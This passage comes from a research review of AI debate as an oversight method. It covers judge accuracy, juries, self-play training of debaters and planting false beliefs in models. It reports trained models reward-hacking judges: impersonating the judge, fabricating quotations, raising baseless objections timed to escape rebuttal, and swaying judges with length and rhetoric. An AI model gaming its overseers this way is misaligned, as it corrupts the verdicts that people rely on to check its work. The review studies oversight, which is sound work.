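Michael and colleagues had more success a year later with longer debates between people. The only parts of the passage their judges saw were short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy.

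*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models. Only the debaters could read the story. To make them more persuasive, the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo draft each argument 16 times and kept the best version. After debates, human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Human judges were also more accurate than model judges in every other procedure the researchers tried.

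These debaters could quote a text that the judge hadn't seen, and what it said didn't depend on anyone's beliefs. A debate about whether to walk to the car wash has no such text, because the judge has already read everything the debaters have. Elasky and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that debate looked best where debaters could reveal hidden evidence and where the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. The 2024 results of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues fit this pattern.

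### Judges who defer to the model

A judge can also pick up the model's errors by trusting it. In most consultancy experiments the adviser is wrong half the time, so judges gain nothing by trusting it. Outside the laboratory, people know that a good model is usually right, so they have more reason to trust it.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people working with a language model had answered hard questions better than either did alone. On the factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who didn't, and participants who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

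Deferring to the model can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 70%, while the model scores 75% on every kind of question. If the person instead defers to the model whenever they don't know the answer, they score 85% ($0.4+0.6\times0.75$) without examining any arguments. On the questions where they defer, they make the same errors as the model.

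In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues tested whether seeing both sides would help people answer questions about law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could talk to it were right 69% of the time. People who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Neither experiment tested a debate in which the two sides could reply to each other.

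Recchia and colleagues say that the judge would ideally have no prior opinion and not know which side the model favours. The second condition is easy to meet when sides are assigned at random, but harder when a proposer defends its own answer, because the judge then knows which answer the stronger model prefers. Elasky and colleagues used the latter design in their experiments. In 14 of 20 combinations of models and procedure, at least 70% of the judge's mistakes were accepting a wrong solution, even though most solutions were right and judges therefore had fewer chances to accept a wrong one than to reject a right one.

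### People who begin with a false belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues chose subjects on which many judges would already have strong opinions. They recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and climate change, who judged factual claims with the help of either two opposed AI advisers (debate) or a single one (consultancy). Debate made judges more accurate than consultancy did, by between 4 and 10 percentage points depending on the subject. Judges with mainstream views gained more, up to 15.2 points on the COVID-19 claims, while sceptical judges gained 4.7.

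So debate moved people towards the truth even when they initially doubted it, but it helped them less than it helped people who already leaned towards the truth. The advisers had probably learned the mainstream position on most of these claims, which would put the sceptical judges in the second row of the table. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the advisers had been sceptics too.

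In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, Carro and colleagues measured each judge's opinion immediately before and after a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in living things). About half of the judges began with the right general belief about their subject and half with the wrong one. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who wrote three turns of at most 100 words each. Each person judged only one debate.

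After reading a debate, participants chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% beforehand. Among those who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although confidence rose. Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time. The debate may have led them to revise their general belief as well, but this result wasn't significantly better than chance.

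The rise of 16 points probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group's initial accuracy was unusually low, well under the 50% that guessing would give. If some participants had been guessing and then guessed again, their accuracy would have risen towards 50% even if the debate had no effect. The percentages imply that 92 people read a debate and 80 consulted an adviser. Afterwards, 53 people in the debate group and 39 in the adviser group were right, a difference that chance could easily produce.

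Other groups in the experiment give more reason to believe in the effect. After reading a debate but before discussing it, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among people who were going to discuss it with other people, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among those who were going to discuss it with two AI models. Neither rise was significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. But every group that read a debate ended above 50%, unlike the consultancy group.

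Judges were also right more often when they were confident. In the combined data from two of the groups, 61.3% of all judgements after a debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An organiser could therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the others for further review. This would be less safe when everyone involved shares a false belief, since people can be as confident in a shared error as in the truth.

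The debaters were copies of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, but they probably didn't share the judges' false beliefs. Most of the weaker AI models that Carro and colleagues used as judges already chose the true statement at least 85% of the time before reading anything, so the debaters presumably knew most of the answers. The experiment is good evidence that mistaken people can learn from debaters who know better, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the debaters are mistaken too.

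### Why model judges gained less

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI judges under two conditions. Some judges gave their own opinion before and after the debate. For others, the researchers wrote a general belief into the instructions, a true one for half of them and a false one for the rest. The table gives the accuracy of the five proprietary judges, with an asterisk marking each significant change.

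| Judge | Own opinion, before and after | Assigned belief, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90%* | 52% → 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60%* |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |

Three small open-weight judges all became less accurate when they gave their own opinion. The decline was significant only for Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72% to 48%.

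High starting accuracy explains some of this, because a judge that is right 93% of the time has few errors left to correct. Relative to their initial errors, the best model judges improved about as much as people did. GPT-5.2's net gain was 37% of its initial errors, while the human gain, from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, was 28%. But high starting accuracy can't explain why some judges got worse, or Gemma's result, since Gemma had plenty of room to improve.

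Some of the judges were probably too weak to evaluate the arguments. A judge that can't tell a good argument from a bad one will tend to perform near chance when both cases are equally fluent, and Gemma did roughly that. But people presumably also know less than the debaters, and they improved. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability is neither very small nor very large, but they didn't vary the gap directly. More argument may help a weak judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics in 2026, letting Alice answer Bob's criticism made a weakened judge almost as accurate as the normal judge was without that extra turn. Carro and colleagues also mention that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models because developers train them to answer questions directly.

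Another possible explanation is that model judges are less open to argument than people are. The results for judges with assigned beliefs seem to support this. After a debate, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% among Claude Sonnet 4 judges told to hold a false belief and rose from 91% to 93% among those told to hold a true one. Both groups moved further towards what they already believed, as people often do when they read evidence on both sides of a question. In consultancy, the judges were easier to move in either direction. Accuracy rose from 11% to 21% among those with false beliefs but fell from 92% to 75% among those with true ones. A second debater can therefore keep judges from abandoning a belief, whether it is true or false.

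However, other models behaved differently. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges given a false belief improved from 4% to 20%. The instructions may also explain some of the stubbornness, because they told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if they heard strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its answer may have given more weight to the first instruction. A belief assigned in this way also isn't much like one learned in training, which is the kind that debaters trained alike would share.

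The remaining possible explanation is shared errors. Claude Opus 4.5 might also have got wrong the statements that a model judge got wrong before the debate, in which case the debater defending the truth was arguing against the answer it would have given itself. That would mainly stop debate from correcting wrong answers, and wouldn't explain why judges abandoned right ones. Model judges may also favour models that resemble them. Claude Sonnet 4, which comes from the same company as the debaters, lost accuracy, but so did the open-weight judges, which come from other companies.

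Carro and colleagues' results therefore fit a mixture of high starting accuracy and weak judging better than they fit shared error, but they don't rule it out. To test for shared error, an experimenter could ask the debater model each question before the debate, then compare cases in which only the judge was wrong with cases in which the debaters were wrong too.

The broad contrast between people and models may not last, either. When the proprietary models judged by giving their own opinions, the two newest (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) improved and the three older ones didn't. The statements were also fairly simple, and no outside experts had checked them.

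### Winning by style

A judge without a prior opinion can still favour a side for bad reasons. To measure this, Liu and colleagues built 68 debates from four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect readers had most often blamed. For each story, a model wrote one plain debate and 16 others in which one side used a rhetorical device. The devices were early anchors, extra length, jargon and fallacies.

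Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for being right. On average, using a device raised a side's share of the verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone because each was based on far fewer people.

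The average probably exaggerates what such devices usually do, because Liu and colleagues selected altered debates that swayed AI judges. Before the experiment, they showed each altered debate to six AI judges and kept it only if it moved at least one towards the side with the device and moved none away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The selected debates also moved people, which suggests that human and AI judges share some of these weaknesses.

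The researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using the device, so the opponent never got the chance to point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. In a real debate it might, although a copy that writes in the same style may not see anything to object to.

Two copies of a model would probably use the same devices, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the effects cancel when both sides use them. Even if neither side gains an advantage, the judge might become less accurate. Suppose 30% of judges notice a decisive clue and the rest guess, so 65% reach the right verdict. If long speeches from both sides halve the share who notice the clue, accuracy falls to 57.5%.

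Some judges seemed able to resist these devices. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side was using a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other considerations, such as motive. This too is only a correlation, but it would be easy to test whether telling judges to look for physical evidence helps.

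Speaking order seemed to matter more than any device. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, Liu and colleagues never reversed the order within a story. That side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference might only mean that the two mysteries where it spoke first were easier to solve.

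Better AI judges are less swayed by padding and answer order, but they are still affected. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured bias towards answers padded with empty text at 0.55 for a very small model and about 0.13 for stronger ones. When the two answers swapped places, the stronger judges changed their verdict in 12–15% of cases, compared with 32% for the small model.

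### Whether a jury helps

Several judges with different biases might outvote the bias of any one judge. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) consider this remedy in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win, and that diverse juries may reduce this danger. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that UK AISI and Anthropic both see such errors as a weak point of debate. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

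The danger is greatest when debaters can choose where the dispute ends. In a recursive debate, they narrow a large question to one small claim, which the judge decides. If the judge is right about 99% of such claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the dispute along 200 routes that each end in a different claim, there is an 87% chance that at least one route ends in a claim the judge gets wrong. With a majority vote of three equally accurate judges who err independently, the chance falls to about 6%. If all three make the same mistakes, it stays at 87%.

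Adding judges can make the verdict less accurate, because a majority vote amplifies whichever way the judges lean. If each of several independent judges is right with probability 60%, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. On a question where a common prejudice lowers each judge's chance to 40%, those majorities are right only 35% and 29% of the time. The second case matters most to a designer worried about shared error.

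With human judges, voting produced the best results that Carro and colleagues recorded. When they took a majority vote among groups of participants who had read debates, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But individuals in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so majority voting added only about one point and confidence-weighted voting about four. Most of the apparent gain came from the debate and from the groups' low starting point. Discussing the case for up to ten minutes did not improve participants' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

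Model juries did worse. Each panel had three or seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges, with beliefs assigned so that the true side had a majority of one in half of the panels and a minority in the other half. Voting ended at 53.8% accuracy with three judges and 56.3% with seven, neither significantly better than where the panels started. This is close to what the design would produce if judges voted for their assigned beliefs, so the result illustrates how voting preserves a majority's error more than it shows anything new about AI juries.

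The judges' discussions with one another are more informative. Requiring consensus reduced the accuracy of three-judge panels from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where most judges had started with the true belief. When panels didn't have to agree, judges in the minority still changed their answer much more often than those in the majority. In three-judge panels, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. Yet the lone judges with the true belief had been slightly more confident on average.

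Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models, but accuracy slipped from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority adopted the right answer 27.8% of the time and abandoned it 11.1% of the time. This is the best evidence so far that diversity among AI judges helps them to correct one another, but the mixed panels also had different demographic characters written into their instructions, so either difference could have caused the improvement. The mixed panels were also more accurate before discussion, perhaps because some of their models were less influenced by a false belief they had been told to hold. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels.

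When one person discussed a debate with two AI models, each assigned to one of the statements, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

Tests of AI juries outside debate show that adding judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates that repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one set of tasks. By the formula for effective votes, seven such votes count as about 1.04 independent ones. The correlations were 0.66 to 0.71 for another model family, MiniMax, and juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest judges shared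 most of their mistakes. Kohli describes earlier work in which panels of small, varied models beat a single large judge, but points out that when errors are correlated, a vote can dilute the best judge's verdict with those of weaker judges that add nothing new.

A judge's most confident errors may be ones that other judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with Jev, a "decision model" that also grades answers. On 83 cases that Jev had got wrong with high confidence, a jury of three stronger language models gave the same wrong verdict 82 times. The answer key may be mistaken in some of these cases, since such different judges disagree with it. But if most are real errors, using the jury to check Jev would have caught almost none of them.

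Even a jury that is right on average may not be enough for oversight debate. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for statements the researchers had assigned, and nobody had searched for the statements a particular jury judged worst. Carro and colleagues cite Voudouris, Witte and Akata's argument that the worst case matters most, since a debater trained to win has a reason to look for those statements. A mixed jury would make them harder to find only if its members were wrong about different things. On subjects where every available judge has learned the same falsehood, they would still be easy to find.

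## What training debaters against a judge does to the verdicts

Most of the AI debaters described so far were told to win but not trained to. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and training puts much stronger pressure on a model than an instruction does. A model told to win uses the arguments it would normally produce. Over many training debates, the arguments that persuade the judge become more common.

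### How self-play training works

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model learns both roles. When the training algorithm works on Bob, the critic, it goes through these steps:

1. The model writes one solution to a problem as Alice.
2. The same model, with different instructions, writes several critiques of that solution as Bob.
3. The judge reads the solution with each critique separately and votes.
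4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the critiques which won more votes become more likely.

On other problems the algorithm compares several of Alice's solutions instead, each followed by a single critique. The judge never changes. Because both roles use the same weights, whatever the model learns as Bob also affects how it plays Alice.

Say Bob writes four critiques of a solution. Three each win two of the judge's eight votes and the fourth wins six, so the average is three. A common training method makes the fourth critique more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to how far each is from the average. The calculation doesn't take into account whether a critique is true, so Bob learns to look for flaws if the fourth one won by exposing a flaw, and to sound certain if it won by sounding certain. Alice likewise learns to do whatever gets her solutions accepted.

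A shared error limits what Bob can learn, because the algorithm can only reinforce critiques he writes. If each critique has a 10% chance of containing the right objection, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight will contain it. If each has a 0.1% chance, this falls to 0.8%. Training may therefore bring out objections that a copy seldom produces. If no copy ever produces the objection, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce, whether the debaters share a blind spot or are deliberately avoiding it. Practice on other problems could still teach Bob a useful habit, such as trying small cases.

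In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first case in which training debaters made a judge more accurate. They trained a small model, Llama3-8B, to debate stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate earlier debates. Training a lone consultant did not make the judge more accurate.

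The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, which probably helped the judge more than their rebuttals did. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. Like the earlier experiments with hidden stories, this one provides little evidence about shared errors.

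### Training on mathematics with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text and trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The debater solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more.

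The researchers compared three kinds of training, and measured accuracy on problems that the model hadn't trained on.

| Training | What decides Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The judge, after reading her solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | The judge, after reading her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Ceiling | A program that has the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. The gain is small and comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

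They consider what happened after the peak more important. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets more reward by exploiting errors in whatever assigns it. Under debate, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer than one the developer has to stop at the right moment.

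Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. For example, a judge who accepts 63 of 70 right solutions and 9 of 30 wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.61. If Alice learns to get 24 of the wrong ones accepted, the coefficient drops to 0.14. She now wins 87% of the verdicts instead of 72%, although she solves no more problems than before. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but held up for much longer under debate.

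The baseline Alice learned to write comments into her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob, and she did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The Alice who trained against Bob didn't learn to impersonate anyone, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

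Some of the difference may come from slower training. To keep debate stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, to a quarter of the baseline's. Also, only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. So at any step, she had probably learned less about pleasing the judge. A baseline with the same reduced learning rate would help show how much of the judge's stability was due to Bob.

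### What the critic learned

Debate worked this well only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. At 150 words, Bob began using bold type and emphatic language, and he sometimes dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players. They also note that a word limit can stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

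The reward also overrode Bob's instructions. In most versions of the prompt, he was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms right solutions and raises only flaws that matter. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and a Bob instructed to attack ended up behaving the same way. If Alice is right and Bob agrees, she will probably win all eight votes and he will get nothing, but if he quibbles about the wording of the problem and wins one vote, he gets 0.125.

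Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helps only if it can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can. When Bob objects to nearly everything, the judge no longer benefits from that ability. Bob's behavior got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. He made up quotations from Alice and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

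To find out whether Bob could do better, the researchers stopped training Alice and trained Bob using the correct answers. He became reasonably good at saying whether her solution was right when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may have been hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from. Since Bob could often tell right solutions from wrong ones, a blind spot he shares with Alice doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle on these problems.

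In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training brought her accuracy back to about the usual peak, evidently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. But this Alice had never lost the ability to find the right answer, and in one early response she wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training only had to make her ignore an instruction, which is easier than correcting a false belief.

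### Two experiments with less encouraging critics

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment from the same year, in which copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated competition mathematics before a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Training with a critic again produced more accurate solutions than training without one, though only in a single set of runs. But the critic learned to make harsh, baseless objections. When it had two turns, it first said the solution appeared correct, then condemned it in its last turn, after the proposer's final chance to reply. The judge came to reject many correct solutions.

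Alice's solutions can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because she only needs right solutions to win more often than wrong ones. If a judge starts by accepting 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and ends by accepting 20% and 5%, it now rejects most right solutions. But a right solution is four times as likely to win as a wrong one, so Alice still has good reason to be right. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to train Alice, but not for one who wants to rely on the verdicts.

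Differences between the experiments could explain why only one critic damaged the judge so badly. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model had easier problems and could already solve most of them, which they think is why the other researchers limited its answers to 768 tokens. That limit still gave the critic several times as much room as Bob had. Bob also dominated when he could write at length, so the word limit is probably an important part of the explanation.

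In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated how likely the solution was to be right. The researchers could strengthen either side by favouring its most successful attempts. For example, drawing ten solutions at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and keeping the one with the highest score raises the top solution's chance of selection from 2% to 18%.

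The experiment used 28 programming tasks, grid puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming tasks, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, which is reward hacking on a small scale. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most damaging critiques instead of using ordinary ones made almost no further difference on average.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Kenton and colleagues that a frozen critic, which doesn't learn, was no better than no critic. They concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The results may differ because choosing the best of ten solutions optimizes against the judge much less than a full training run does. A fixed critic may be good enough until Alice learns which errors it never mentions. Selecting among answers to one question also can't teach a model a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the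 judge.

Arcadia's critics, unlike Bob, also had no private reasoning. They often listed several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious, so selecting among their critiques may have helped less. Kenton and colleagues' tests with frozen critics were preliminary, and neither result settles whether the critic has to learn.

Arcadia's averages also hide differences between tasks. On five of the ten programming tasks, favouring stronger critiques improved accuracy because they gave a specific input on which the program failed. On another task, even the strongest critiques gave no such input, and favouring them reduced accuracy. A blind spot shared by the debaters would have the same effect, because if no critique identifies the real flaw, selection favours whatever else persuades the judge.

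A critique can lead the judge to the correct verdict even when its own calculation is wrong. One program had to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, its formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and reported a match, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. After a stronger critique gave the answer as 4, the judge put that chance at 0%. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average.

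### Errors that the judge shares

The debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Alice and Bob, had the same weights, so they presumably shared many errors. Alice still became more accurate when trained with Bob than without, so sharing weights evidently doesn't prevent debate training from working on mathematics. But Bob can check mathematics by calculation, and most facts can't be checked that way.

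The results also don't separate errors that Alice made on one attempt from those that Bob would have made too. At their peaks, the model trained by debate got about 25% of the problems wrong and the model trained on correct answers got about 23% wrong. Training on correct answers must therefore have taught the model something that debate didn't. Errors shared by Alice, Bob and the judge could explain some of this gap, but so could noisy votes or Bob's word limit.

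The judge also resembled the debaters, because both were Gemini models with similar designs and training data. Kenton and colleagues warn that people supervising a superhuman system might face different problems. They add that developers may well use one generation of models to judge the next, which would make the resemblance realistic. The resemblance would also make shared errors more dangerous.

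Suppose that, on the car-wash question, the judge gives seven of its eight votes to a solution that says "walk" and only three of eight to one that says "drive". Alice then earns 0.875 for the wrong answer and 0.375 for the right one, so if she sometimes says "drive", training will make her say it less often. Bob can reverse this by pointing out that the car has to be at the car wash, if that brings the votes for walking below three. If he never makes the point, or the judge ignores it, training will make the shared error more common.

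### A test with a planted false belief

To measure this effect, an experimenter has to know which false beliefs the debaters share, and the most direct way is to plant one. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of planting beliefs. A model given a falsehood in its instructions often used it, but tended to abandon it when challenged. Instructions might therefore not be strong enough for debaters, although Carro and colleagues used them to assign beliefs to judges.

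A better method was to train the model further on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from an imaginary world in which the claim was true. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages. One false claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether a model would apply the belief as well as repeat it by giving it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven.

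Two of the tests resemble a critic's work. In the first, Slocum and colleagues asked a model to find what was false in a text that contained the planted claim. It usually missed the claim, except when the claim was among the least plausible. In the second, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns. Most models whose beliefs had been planted by documents kept them, and they often tried to convince Claude instead. Giving a model more time to reason also made almost no difference.

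A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law was an exception. It used this law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text. Its error resembles the car-wash error, where models have the right knowledge but don't use it. The results for more plausible falsehoods are discouraging, because a critic that shares its opponent's false belief may not notice it even when told that the text contains an error. However, nobody trained or rewarded these models for finding the falsehood, and there was no judge to persuade.

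Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which two debaters with the same planted belief argue before a judge. It would need four kinds of debate, all with assigned sides and otherwise identical debaters. The table shows what the earlier Elo model predicts if defending the truth is worth 100 points and defending one's own belief is worth 150.

| Who holds the planted false belief | Lead of the true side | Chance that the truth wins |
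|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 250 | 81% |
| Only the debater defending the falsehood | 100 | 64% |
| Only the debater defending the truth | 100 | 64% |
| Both debaters | −50 | 43% |

The real numbers would differ. But if the truth did worse when only its own defender held the false belief than when only the opponent did, the belief would be doing more than reducing that defender's conviction, perhaps by keeping it from seeing the best objection. The first three leads can also be used to predict the fourth, as 100 + 100 − 250 = −50. If the truth did worse than that when both debaters held the belief, sharing it would do additional harm.

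The experimenter could then plant the same belief in the judge and repeat all four. After that, self-play training would show whether the debaters gradually correct the belief or get better at defending it. Some of the planted claims should conflict with facts the debaters can work out from the question, while others should be impossible to check without outside knowledge. If training corrected only the first kind, the good results on mathematics would probably not carry over to questions of fact.

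Before any of this, the experimenter would have to check that the debaters hold the belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that training on invented documents sometimes fails to plant a belief, especially an implausible one. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a check that would suit debaters. It challenges a model's answer with rebuttals and grades the model's final conclusion, ignoring any labels the model attaches to its own statements. The experimenter should repeat the check outside a debate after training, because a debater can learn to argue well for the truth without coming to believe it.

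A planted belief may also be easier to correct than a natural one. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, and these could tell most planted falsehoods from true statements, though not the most plausible ones. The model may therefore have kept some trace of what it had learned before, although this doesn't prove that it disbelieved the falsehoods. If debaters can use such traces, the experiment would overestimate how well debate corrects an error the models learned in their original training.
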